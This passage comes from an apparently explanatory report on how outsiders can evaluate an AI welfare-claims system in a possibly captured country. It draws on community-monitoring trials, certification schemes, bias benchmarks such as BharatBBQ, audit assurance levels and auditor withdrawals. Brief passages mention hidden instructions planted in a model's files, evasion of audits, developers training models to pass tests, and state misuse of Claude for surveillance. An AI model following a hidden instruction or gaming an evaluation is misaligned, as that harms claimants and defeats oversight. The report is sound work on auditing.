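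In *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) put that first-year fall at 26% and report that deaths were still 23% lower more than four years after the programme began. They also tried the meetings without report cards at 13 other clinics, and found little effect compared with 12 clinics that had no programme. Villagers without the cards mostly asked for more money and supplies from higher authorities, while those with the cards concentrated on things the staff could change, such as absences, opening hours and waiting times. The two trials were too small for a precise comparison, but the difference in what people asked for is plausible, because villagers without figures could not easily tell whether a nurse was lazy or the clinic had run out of drugs.

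Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018) confirmed the changes in staff behaviour and clinic use in their replication, *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, but had reservations about other results.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, copied the 2009 programme as closely as they could and tested it on a larger scale. Their main analysis covers 187 clinics in 16 districts and 7,288 households. Twenty months after the programme began, villagers were no more likely to monitor or pressure staff. They didn't use the clinics more, and child deaths hadn't fallen. The quality of care and patients' satisfaction each rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and clinics ran out of important drugs less often.

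Raffler and colleagues think the later trial found so much less mainly because Uganda had become healthier. In 2004, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, compared with 59 when the later programme began. Even in the later trial, child deaths fell around the clinics that had started with higher child mortality. One of the similar trials they compare, in Sierra Leone, also reduced child deaths, where the starting rate was 145 per 1,000.

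They also point out that villagers had no way to punish bad staff, that staff could blame the government for shortages, and that people in a semi-authoritarian country may fear that complaining will look like opposition. These are good reasons for the later programme to fail, but most of them also applied in 2004, so they don't explain why the two trials had different results. Attendance doesn't explain it either, because the meetings reached only a small minority of households both times.

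Chance could explain some of the difference. Only 25 clinics received the first programme, and a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed the result. The four-year follow-up studied the same clinics, so any luck in which clinics were chosen would have affected its results too.

In the later trial, the improvement in care was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings. The researchers didn't assign officials at random, so those places may have differed in other ways. But the officials' presence may have helped because, unlike villagers, they could discipline staff. For the welfare system, a report card on each office's wrongful rejections would help claimants make specific complaints, but they would still need a court, lender or official willing to act on them.

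### Votes and voices in certification

Certification schemes have gone further than these programmes and given outsiders votes. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes at its general assembly. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the "north") have half the votes and members from poorer countries (the "south") have the other half. Northern businesses therefore have only a sixth of the total vote, however many of them join.

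Fixed shares protect a scheme against an influx of new members from one side, but they make small groups tempting targets. Suppose an AI scheme copied these chambers, required a majority in each, and had 40 members in its southern social group. A government that enrolled 41 friendly charities could control that group's votes, which would give it half the votes in the social chamber, enough to block any rule.

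The votes decide the scheme's policies, but certifiers decide whether a particular forest passes, so good rules and a fair vote don't ensure consistent certification. Greenpeace International, an early supporter of the FSC, let its membership lapse in 2018 and complained that certifiers applied the standard unevenly, especially in countries with weak governance.

Local people can also attend meetings without being heard. Emmanuelle Cheyns observed this at meetings of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (*Making "Minority Voices" Heard in Transnational Roundtables*, 2014). The discussions suited people who could negotiate on behalf of an interest group and speak in technical terms. Villagers and small farmers who talked about losing their land, or what a place meant to them, struggled to get others to treat this as relevant. Local organisations helped by preparing them and by insisting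 that participants discuss justice as well as technical criteria.

An evaluator of the welfare system could easily repeat this mistake by asking claimants to comment on a finished list of error measures. It would do better to hear their complaints first, in their own language, and then publish which test each complaint led to or why it led to none.

### Monitors in Indonesian forests and Uzbek cotton fields

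Indonesia's timber-legality system gives civil-society groups a formal part in collecting evidence. Companies need a certificate from a private auditor, and the rules allow independent monitors to object to the auditor's decision. If the auditor's answer doesn't satisfy them, they can complain to the national accreditor. In 2010, local groups formed a network, JPIK, to do this work. Its members live near the forests and can return after an auditor has left.

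The monitors cannot withdraw a certificate, though. Their complaints go first to the firm that made the decision and then to a state body, and they have often lacked money and access to company documents. Auditors still missed or overlooked the violations that *Tempo* reported, but that doesn't prove the monitors failed, since nobody knows how many violations there would have been without them. The monitors also helped to defend the whole system in 2020, when Indonesia's trade ministry dropped the requirement for exporters to show a legality licence. After objections from civil society and others, the ministry cancelled the change before it took effect.

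The Uzbek cotton harvest allows a more direct comparison between local and international monitors. For many years the government made teachers, nurses, students and others pick cotton each autumn. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, began monitoring the harvest in 2013 and later did so under an agreement with the World Bank, which was lending to Uzbek agriculture. Its early teams included people from official Uzbek bodies, such as the state-aligned trade union federation. In 2015 the ILO noted that many interviewees seemed to have been briefed in advance. It found no conclusive evidence of forced labour in the World Bank's projects.

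Local activists worked without the government's permission. Some reported to the Uzbek-German Forum for Human Rights, a Berlin-based group now called Uzbek Forum. They spoke to pickers privately and collected the orders that officials had sent to schools and hospitals. They reported forced labour in an area where the World Bank was financing a project. The police repeatedly detained one of the best-known activists, Elena Urlaeva (on reprisals, see "Getting access, protecting evaluators, publishing results and withdrawing").

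The activists found their cases through contacts, so they couldn't reliably estimate what share of all pickers had been forced. The ILO could visit the whole country and interview thousands of people, but the reliability of its early interviews depended on pickers' willingness to speak in front of people from official bodies. By 2018, it was interviewing pickers without officials present, and independent activists had joined its monitors. It estimated that about 170,000 people, or 7% of pickers, had been forced to work that year, and about 102,000 the next.

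After the 2021 harvest, the ILO and Uzbek Forum largely agreed. The ILO estimated that about 1% of pickers were forced, and Uzbek Forum found no systematic forced labour imposed by the central government. In March 2022 the Cotton Campaign, a coalition that included Uzbek Forum, ended its call for companies to boycott Uzbek cotton. The ILO had already judged that forced labour was no longer systematic, but the boycott lasted until the local monitors agreed. Foreign buyers had good reason to wait for the local monitors, who had less access and worse statistics than the ILO but had reported what official monitors missed.

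### How to pack a panel and how to notice

A government required to consult local people can favour its own supporters. It can set up its own charities, invite only groups that depend on its grants, or hold meetings in the capital during working hours. A developer can do much the same by funding a patients' association or a digital-skills charity and then nominating it to the panel.

The investigator should find out who nominated each member, when the group began, who funds it and whether it has ever publicly disagreed with the ministry. She should also ask which well-known groups are missing from the panel. A young organisation with a state grant may still be honest, so she also needs to see how the panel behaves.

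An evaluator can test whether a ministry's panel is biased by giving the same 100 rejected claims to that panel and to one drawn at random from claimants. Suppose the ministry's panel finds that 8 of the rejections were wrong, and the claimants' panel finds the same 8 and 12 more. If the panels differed only through carelessness, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all 12 would favour the ministry about once in 4,000 times. But the claimants may have been too generous, so a third reader should judge the 12 disputed files without knowing which panel said what.

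If the ministry supplies the list of names for the random panel, it can leave out the people with the strongest complaints, as Indonesia's neighbourhood heads apparently did. The investigator could recruit through several channels that the ministry doesn't control, such as schools, unions, clinics and places of worship, and check whether the answers differ between them. She should apply the same checks to groups that the opposition or a rival developer recommends.

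### Adapting a bias test to India

The Indian version of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) shows how much work the first two roles can involve. The original BBQ gives a language model a short story about two people and a question about which of them did something. At first the story doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is that the answer is unknown. A model that picks one of the people is probably relying on a stereotype. A longer version of the story then supplies the answer, to test whether the model gives it.

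Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, adapted this test to India. Their work follows the five steps that Dias lists for such a project:

1. **Check the questions.** They kept 184 of the original question templates, 20 of them with changes, and removed 16. They also dropped questions about race in the American sense. To find out what was missing, they collected 241 responses from across India about stereotypes people had observed, and combined these with published research. They then wrote 139 new templates, including 25 about caste.
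2. **Have local people verify them.** Two reviewers who knew Indian society judged whether each new template captured the intended stereotype.
3. **Translate.** Software translated the resulting 49,108 examples into seven Indian languages.
4. **Check the translations.** The software translated each example back into English. If the meaning had changed too much, a speaker of the language corrected it. Two more people per language rated a sample of 200 sentences.
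5. **Develop new measures.** They added a score for stereotyping that separates it from a simple preference for one group's name.

The fifth step is easiest to understand from the formulas. Half of the questions ask who fits the stereotype, and half ask who doesn't. For stories without an answer, let $S$ be the number of times the model picks the stereotyped group and $N$ the number of times it picks the other group, out of $T$ questions. The older score and the new one are

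$$B = \frac{S - N}{T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B' = \frac{S_{\text{fits}} + N_{\text{doesn't}}}{T}$$

where the subscripts show which kind of question the model was answering. Suppose a model follows the stereotype on all 100 questions. It picks the stereotyped group 50 times and the other group 50 times, so the older score is 0 and suggests no bias at all. The new score is 1. The new score has a weakness too, because a model that guesses at random and never admits ignorance will get 0.5. Evaluators should therefore report both scores and how often the model said it didn't know.

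Reviewing the templates, rating the sentences and correcting the translations could take almost 11 weeks of full-time work, divided among speakers of seven languages. If each reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 139 new templates, the reviewing would take 46 hours. The rating would take 93 hours at two minutes per rating, and the corrections would take 286 hours if 5% of the 344,000 translations needed one minute each. This estimate excludes the time to write the templates and run the models.

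Foreign evaluators would have missed some of what the new test covers. In one caste question, two people discuss their finances and the model has to say which is business-minded. One has a surname such as Agarwal or Goyal, which many Indians associate with the Baniya, a trading caste. A tester who didn't know this wouldn't notice that the surname suggests a caste.

Tomar and colleagues tried the test on five small models, all now old. When the stories gave no answer, an Indian model, Sarvam, scored close to zero on the original test, but 0.14 on caste and 0.24 on region in the Indian version, both on the older score. It may have seen the original test during training. Google's Gemma scored 0.025 in English and 0.15 in Bengali. But the new test didn't always show more bias. Meta's Llama fell from 0.55 to about zero on questions about age, and every model except Sarvam scored near zero on caste,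 although the older score can hide stereotyping, as described above.

Local people can overlook one another as well. The researchers used a stereotype from their survey only if at least three people mentioned it. If one Indian in 100 belongs to a group that suffers from a particular stereotype, and only members of the group mention it, a survey of 241 people has a 43% chance of producing the three mentions needed. The published research reduces this risk, but those who wrote it may have overlooked the same groups.

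*Inspect India Evals* (2026), by another Indian team, also lists 13 categories for its bias test, but its list includes tribal communities and urban or rural identity and leaves out sexual orientation. So when an evaluator asks "the local community" what to test, the answer depends on whom it asks. If most members of a panel belong to dominant castes, they might sincerely see no need to test for caste.

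### Which faults need local knowledge

| Possible fault | What local people would know | Other skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting claimants whose surnames suggest a low caste | Which surnames suggest which caste | Statistics, to rule out other explanations |
| Treating valid documents as incomplete | How local offices really issue papers | Few, given access to the files |
| Missing coded hate speech | Current slang and its targets | Testing at scale |
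| Writing convincing scam messages | Which stories people fall for | Skill at getting round a model's safeguards |
| Approving certain claims because of a hidden instruction | Who would benefit | Access to the model's files, software security |
| Helping someone to make a biological weapon | Very little | Biology, secure facilities, experience with advanced models |

For the first four faults, an evaluator without local knowledge might not recognise a failure. Dias notes that Western tests for toxic language can miss the coded words people use elsewhere, and that fraud using AI is among the most prevalent risks in Southeast Asia. A foreign laboratory could measure how fluently a model writes a scam in Thai or Vietnamese without knowing whether anyone would believe it.

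Wide participation in testing for biological weapons risks could do harm, because the test questions and answers might be dangerous. Living in the country also doesn't help anyone judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. A panel of claimants shouldn't vote on such a finding, but it can reasonably ask who made it and who checked it. The specialists don't have to be foreign, since a biologist in Nairobi or Delhi could have the necessary skills.

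For the welfare system, a panel of claimants from several regions and social groups could choose the complaints that the legal-aid group turns into test claims, while the foreign institute also looks for hidden instructions. If the panel could veto the report, the ministry would have a reason to pack it, because a captured majority could suppress the report. It would be safer to let the panel publish its own statement alongside the report. A packed panel could still use the statement to praise the system, but it couldn't stop anyone from reading the evidence.

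## Getting access, protecting evaluators, publishing results and withdrawing

Claimants can help choose good tests, but the evaluators will learn little if they never see the system that decides real claims. The ministry could show them a demonstration copy with more lenient settings, or the real model without the records of what officials did with its answers.

### What the evaluator has to see

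The evaluators need the version of the model that is in use and its settings, such as the score below which it rejects a claim. They also need logs of its inputs and outputs. Records of the officials' decisions are just as important, because a caseworker who is supposed to check every rejection may be confirming 200 an hour. The evaluators also have to talk to claimants, since no log records that a text message reached the wrong member of a family.

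Claimants can also help check that the test copy matches the real system. Suppose the evaluators collect application papers and decision letters from 100 claimants, without going through the ministry, and run the same claims through the test copy. If the real system's settings lead to a different decision in 3% of claims, the chance of at least one mismatch is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a model that answers inconsistently, so the evaluators should run each claim several times before they accuse anyone.

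### Four levels of assurance

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what it could see. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of leading AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors might conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of the model, some internal documents and interviews | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
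| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, records of decisions | The company ran its own tests as described, and the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and relevant staff, continuous monitoring | The company has trained no large model in secret | Collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
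| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | The company kept to its commitments, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice and the top two levels not yet feasible. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they were very unsure of these figures. One AAL-2 audit could use up half of what India first set aside for AI trust and safety.

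The lower levels rely on trust that may not exist in a captured country. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and at AAL-2 they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Neither level offers much protection if the ministry and the developer both want to hide a fault. But a fault is real however little the evaluators saw, so evaluators with limited access can still prove that a system is faulty, though not that it is sound.

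The welfare system's evaluators don't need everything in the table, because nobody suspects the ministry of secretly training a large model. They could borrow the most useful AAL-2 methods, such as repeating a sample of the developer's tests and asking staff how they make decisions in practice.

### What anyone can learn without permission

If the ministry refuses access, evaluators can still ask the underlying model to assess invented claims, provided its developer sells that model to the public. A model with open weights is better still, because evaluators can download it and run it on their own computers, where nobody can cut them off or see their questions. But neither kind of test reveals the instructions, settings and data that the ministry added.

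Requests for public records can sometimes fill that gap. Rotterdam released the model it had used to rank welfare recipients by fraud risk, and in 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published an analysis of which traits raised a person's score. A captured ministry would probably refuse such a request, but the investigator could then ask the lender or the developer's home government, which may hold copies of the contract and have better disclosure rules.

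Complaints are good evidence that a fault exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Suppose the ministry rejects 10,000 claims, and 300 of the claimants bring their letters to the legal-aid group, which finds that 60 of the rejections were wrong. The group shouldn't report an error rate of 20%, because people who were wrongly rejected are more likely to come forward. The letters alone are consistent with any rate from 0.6% to 97.6%. But if 40 of the 60 errors involve the same unread text message, the group has found a likely cause, and a court or lender has a reason to demand a random sample.

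Testing without permission can also be dangerous. A developer's terms of use may forbid it, and sending the ministry invented claims could count as fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protection for researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted practices. This protection would do little for researchers if the ministry controlled the prosecutors.

### Secrets, borders and bargaining power

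Developers have real secrets to protect, as do companies in a takeover. Those companies often let a "clean team" read confidential files but keep its members out of decisions where they could exploit what they read. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI, such as having evaluators work on the developer's premises or dividing sensitive material among them. Secure arrangements should also hide the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass. Anthropic and the British AI safety institute have tried software for this purpose, but as of January 2026 they had tried it only on small systems that weren't in public use. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold results, though, since competitors learn nothing about how to build a system from the share of valid claims it rejects.

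Laws that keep personal data inside a country are harder to work around. Dias notes that removing names and other identifying details could have protected privacy as well as AICE Africa's technique did in Kenya, for a fraction of the cost. For the welfare system, the foreign institute could send its testing software to the legal-aid group, which would run it locally and export only the totals. The group would need its own computer, because the ministry could alter results produced on a ministry computer.

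American law can also restrict access. Dias explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars companies from giving foreign authorities people's messages, photos or cloud documents, even anonymised ones, unless the country has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States or an agreement under its CLOUD Act. This hampers an honest regulator investigating what a chatbot told its users, but it also stops a captured one from reading the opposition's conversations under the pretext of an audit. Claimants can avoid the restriction by giving evaluators their own messages.

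Governments may also be afraid to ask for access. The European Union's AI Act requires foreign companies to hand over documents, and provoked threats of tariffs. Dias expects a poorer country with similar rules could face similar pressure, and such countries have less power to resist, especially if they depend on aid. A government has more bargaining power when it is buying a system, before it signs the contract. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into public purchasing, and several small countries buying the same system could demand the same terms. In the imagined country, the ministry doesn't want an honest evaluation, so the development bank would have to make access a condition of its loan.

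### What to settle before the work begins

Developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Evaluators should therefore agree on the following terms with developers before anyone knows the result.

| Term | What to agree | What it guards against |
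|---|---|---|
| Scope | The deployed version, the types of claim and the dates; the report will list every refusal of access | An easier system in place of the real one |
| Publication | Evaluators publish without approval; the developer has 14 days to correct facts and point out real secrets | A "review" that never ends |
| Silence | Someone abroad announces the start of the work, and announces on a fixed date if no report has appeared | A buried report |
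| Evidence | Encrypted copies abroad, or digital fingerprints of files that can't legally leave | Seizure or alteration of records |
| People | Lawyers, relocation money and continued pay for local staff; secrecy for witnesses | Local people paying for the findings |
| Duration | The agreement lasts until publication | A forced exit like that of CICIG in Guatemala |

Even an official body may have to withhold its evidence if it has no right to publish it, as Italy's National Contact Point did with the mediator's report on the Karachi fire.

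The deadline lets people learn something from a missing report. Suppose evaluators find a serious fault in 40% of systems, and the ministry blocks 80% of the reports that describe one and 10% of the rest. If people know that an evaluation began and that its deadline has passed, the chance that the missing report describes a serious fault is $0.32/(0.32 + 0.06)$, or 84%. If nobody announced the start, they can't tell a blocked report from an evaluation that never took place.

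The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, has already used silence in this way. In February 2021, it asked eight firms about forced labour in Xinjiang, China, including whether their translators came from the state. Four replied, and *Auditors answer questions on their approach in Xinjiang* names the four that didn't: Bureau Veritas, Deloitte, Ernst & Young and KPMG. Customers could then question those firms themselves, though silence doesn't prove that a firm did bad audits.

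Evidence needs protection from the moment the evaluators collect it. If they send digital fingerprints of the ministry's files abroad on the first day, the ministry can't later produce altered files without someone noticing. Splitting the password to the encrypted copies between people in different countries would prevent the police from forcing one local employee to open them.

### Reprisals

Local staff usually run the greatest risk. Verité, an American non-profit, checks working conditions in companies' supply chains. In April 2021 Chinese security forces raided the office of its local partner, and by August the authorities had closed the partner down (Wei, Xiao and Moss, *China closes U.S. labour auditor as tensions mount over forced labour allegations*, 2021). In June 2021 the US State Department said it was deeply concerned by reports that supply-chain auditors in China had faced detention,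 threats, harassment and constant surveillance (Axios, *State Dept. fears Chinese threats to labor auditors*, 2021). The Chinese authorities accused the partner of inventing evidence of forced labour in the cotton industry, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Shenzhen Verite's closure due to "fabricated" report on Xinjiang*, 2021). Verité had no operations in Xinjiang, but that didn't protect its local colleagues.

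A government can also use ordinary data rules against investigators. In March 2023 Chinese police detained five local employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for collecting information without approval. An AI evaluator that surveyed claimants without a permit could face the same accusation.

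In March 2017, police in Uzbekistan detained Elena Urlaeva, an activist who monitored the cotton harvest, shortly before she was due to meet representatives of the World Bank and the ILO. The authorities then held her in a psychiatric hospital for several weeks. Evaluators should therefore let witnesses decide how and when to make contact, and keep meetings with them off any schedule the ministry can see.

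Universities aren't necessarily safer than campaign groups. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) analyses 382 attacks on higher education communities around the world. That figure covers attacks of every kind, so it doesn't measure the danger to a university's AI laboratory.

Leaving the country does not end the danger either. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. State-linked organisations, their contractors and spyware sellers had used its model Claude, in some cases to watch dissidents living abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) called on AI companies to do more to curb such misuse, including through notification and the preservation of evidence.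 An evaluator's contract could require the developer to warn the evaluator if anyone uses the developer's models to track its staff or witnesses.

### What the report should disclose

A reader far from the ministry needs to know how the evaluation came about as well as what it found. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary for this purpose. An audit card gives reasons for the choices the evaluators made, states their assumptions and limits, and describes six features of the work. A short card for the welfare system might look like this:

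| Feature | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who did the work | Four engineers from a foreign institute; six benefits advisers from a legal-aid group, names withheld for their safety |
| What they evaluated | Version in use in March, disability claims only; findings expire when the model or benefit rules change |
| How | Two readers checked each of 500 randomly chosen rejections against the claimant's file |
| Access and resources | Settings and logs for six weeks, no access to the model's files |
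| Integrity | Evaluators chosen by public draw and paid from a fund abroad; the ministry can close the legal-aid group |
| Review | A foreign university re-read 50 files; the developer had 14 days to correct facts |

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators. Only three gave any details about how evaluators were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts, and seven specified the access and resources the evaluators had. None specified when its findings would expire. Practice may have improved since. Filling in a card takes time that a small group may not have, and a dishonest evaluator can lie on it, though specific claims are easier to check than a vague assurance of independence.

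Ghanem and Al-Bander offer a shorter disclosure for audits of AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. It grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first, described earlier, covers who controls the auditor. The second covers components that the auditor and the audited system share, such as a base model, because they may also share blind spots. The third covers the type of evidence: the agent's own account (0), logs that its provider controls (1), records that reveal later tampering (2), or records that also rule out fabrication at the start (3). The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

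Their example is an agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders. If the company's internal auditors check it with a second agent built on the same model and with the provider's logs, the grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. An outside firm with a different model, a fixed rule-checker and fully protected records would score 2, 3 and 3, or 2 overall.

The reason for penalising shared components is mathematical. If the audited system and the auditor each miss a fault with probability $p$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

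$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, both miss 1% of faults if their misses are unrelated, and 10% if they always miss the same ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about two independent opinions, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, both would miss 5% of faults. The panel scored text and didn't audit anything, so the 5% figure is a rough guide.

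In their model, an internal team with a different AI model and fully protected records does far better than an outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model. On the type of fault each is worst at exposing, the internal team finds and reports 51.6% and the outside firm 8.9%. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, including the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. If fear of the ministry cut that reporting rate below about 10%, the outside firm would do better.

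For the welfare system, legal-aid workers who read files by hand share no AI components with the model. But if their files and logs come only from the ministry, which could have altered them, the evidence grade is at most 1, and so is the overall grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to state what it covers, because a genuine log might leave out everyone who applied on paper.

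### The auditors who left Xinjiang

Sometimes no contract or disclosure can make an evaluation worth doing. In Xinjiang, where the government denies using forced labour, auditors faced detention and had to rely on government-approved translators, while workers risked punishment for telling the truth. By September 2020 Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, Sumerra, RINA and the certifier WRAP had told *The Wall Street Journal* that they wouldn't do labour audits there. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Five audit firms to stop labour-audits in Xinjiang* (2020) notes that three of the five had conducted or commissioned audits in the region before. The following month the Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes responsible cotton growing, ended all its work there and called the region "an increasingly untenable operating environment", as Human Rights Watch (2020) reported.

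Critics had already explained that by staying, auditors gave brands a reason to keep buying. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) describes an audit that found no forced labour, and a clothing brand's similar claim about a factory owned by the textile company Huafu. Yet Huafu's training manager had told Chinese media that the government was sending the company workers.

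Part of the problem was the method. ELEVATE, a company that had carried out more than 10,000 social audits, admitted in 2019 that such audits "are not designed to capture" forced labour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Social Audit Reforms and the Labor Rights Ruse* (2020). The audits were already a weak way to detect forced labour, and surveillance in Xinjiang made them useless there.

After the auditors left, brands could less easily use audits to defend their sourcing. WITA's *What Forced Labor in Xinjiang Means for Supply Chain Due Diligence* reports that in 2020 the US House of Representatives voted 406 to 3 for a bill that called the audits unreliable and would have barred imports from Xinjiang unless there was compelling evidence that they were free of forced labour. A later version became law, and Supply Chain Dive reports that customs officers detained $1.7 billion of goods in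 about a year. It is much harder to tell whether workers' lives improved, partly because so few outsiders can go and ask them.

### The FSC in Russia and Belarus

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) left Russia in stages. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, it suspended all certificates for trading Russian wood because of the forest industry's connection to the war. Companies could keep their forest management certificates but couldn't sell the wood as certified. Environmental groups had asked for this compromise, according to Lesprom's *FSC International cancels all certificates issued in Russia*. In March 2023, FSC (2023) announced that ASI, which accredits its certifiers, would stop work in Russia because it could no longer guarantee the safety of the people involved in oversight. The remaining certificates then ended.

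In Belarus, the problem began before the invasion. FSC Ukraine's *No FSC material from Russia and Belarus until the invasion ends* (2022) says that ASI had already ended accreditation there after an investigation, citing breaches of labour requirements and risks to people involved in audits. FSC adds that the authorities had dissolved every environmental group, so it could no longer bring together the different interest groups. It says it will return when it has evidence that the conditions for its work exist again.

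Former FSC staff in Russia founded a replacement, Forest Etalon, which kept the FSC's standards. In 2025, Holst interviewed its head, Nikolay Shmatkov, in *We just cannot leave the forests alone*.

| | Before the withdrawal | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area certified to FSC standards | 62 million hectares | 6.5 million |
| Area certified under all schemes | 70 million hectares | 35 million |
| Intact forest protected under those standards | About 3 million hectares | 12,000 |

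Shmatkov says that companies with valuable old forests moved to rival schemes with weaker rules, some of them effectively under state control. He wants the FSC to support his work, so he has a reason to stress the damage. The last row also measures forest under protection rather than trees cut down. But others describe similar pressures. Timberbiz quotes Olga Ilina as saying that the timber company Segezha stopped observing a logging moratorium as soon as it lost access to buyers who cared about the environment. Lesprom's *Forest Etalon certification in Russia covers just 13% of FSC's former area* reports that in 2024 the Russian branch of the retailer Leroy Merlin, under new owners, began accepting wood certified under any Russian scheme.

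The withdrawal can't account for all of this, because European sanctions on Russian timber would have removed many of those buyers anyway. Tysiachniouk and Vorbrugg (2025), in *The transformation of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) Certification Scheme in Russia*, also found that former staff used Forest Etalon to preserve the FSC's standards, so the FSC kept some influence after it left. But Forest Etalon lacks ASI's supervision. A Russian organisation now checks its quality, and foreign buyers have to decide how far to trust it.

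### When to refuse or leave

People who want evaluators to stay point to the people who would be left behind. Shmatkov notes that more than 50 Indigenous nations live in Russia's intact forests and aren't responsible for the war. Some firms feared that boycotting Xinjiang would drive abuses further underground, according to The Week's *At least 5 organizations say they won't help brands audit supply chains*. People who want evaluators to leave answer that an audit unable to find abuse helps those responsible for it.

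Evaluators can resolve much of this disagreement by deciding separately whether to issue a verdict and whether to stay in contact. A verdict can serve as a false seal of approval, but collecting complaints and keeping records doesn't have to. In Russia, the FSC stopped endorsing the wood but continued for a year to certify how companies managed the forests. This compromise was imperfect, since forest certification was still an endorsement, and it ended when the work became too dangerous.

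The evaluators of the welfare system should refuse to issue a verdict, or withdraw one they have issued, if the answer to any of these questions is no:

1. **Could they find a serious fault if one existed?** Suppose that 60% of systems are sound and that restrictions prevent even honest evaluators from finding 90% of faults. A system that passes then has a 62.5% chance of being sound, but a public that assumed a normal evaluation would believe 94%.
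2. **Could they publish a bad result?** A right to publish only good news would turn the report into advertising.
3. **Can local staff and witnesses take part without a serious risk of prison or violence?** They should judge the risk themselves and be free to drop out, but their consent doesn't oblige a foreign institute to let them take any risk.

If only the first or second answer is no, the evaluators can keep working without giving a verdict, as long as someone such as a court or lender still uses their evidence. If the third answer is no, local work should stop, though colleagues abroad can still analyse what they already have.

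The evaluators should publish these conditions before they start. Shmatkov believes the FSC had good reasons to leave Russia, including safety, but says the authorities and many others there still think it left for political reasons. A ministry would find that accusation harder to make against an evaluator that had said from the start it would leave if officials sat in on interviews. When they leave, the evaluators should publicly withdraw any pass, explain why, tell claimants where to send complaints and say what would bring them back.

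If the ministry does insist on sitting in, the foreign institute should announce that it can't reach a verdict and publish whatever it has learned from logs and letters, without identifying anyone. The legal-aid group, whose members have to go on living there, should decide for itself whether to continue, and its funding shouldn't depend on its decision.

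## Testing the current plans for international AI evaluation

If the foreign institute refuses to work with ministry officials in the room, the ministry can wait for a less demanding evaluator. The ministry would have more trouble avoiding an international body that many governments supported and whose terms it had accepted before it had anything to hide. Interest in such bodies has grown quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

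### What governments and companies have promised

Twenty countries and the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 a day later. The call asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations would coordinate standards and ensure that countries in every region had "trusted evaluation". The leaders also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed certain thresholds. The call does not specify who is qualified to evaluate, or whose trust an evaluator needs.

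On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold benchmarks and test results. But developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is much weaker than the September call. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration.

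The Paris signatories also put safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities". In the imagined country, that would probably mean the ministry or the accreditor whose head it appoints, so the government could sign the declaration without giving up any control. The confidential channels that the declaration promises whistleblowers would be of little use if the ministry ran them.

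Some leading developers also want international evaluation. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their support matters because developers control access to the models. But both were talking about catastrophic risks, and a model could be cleared of those and still misread disability claims.

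### Bodies that share methods and evidence

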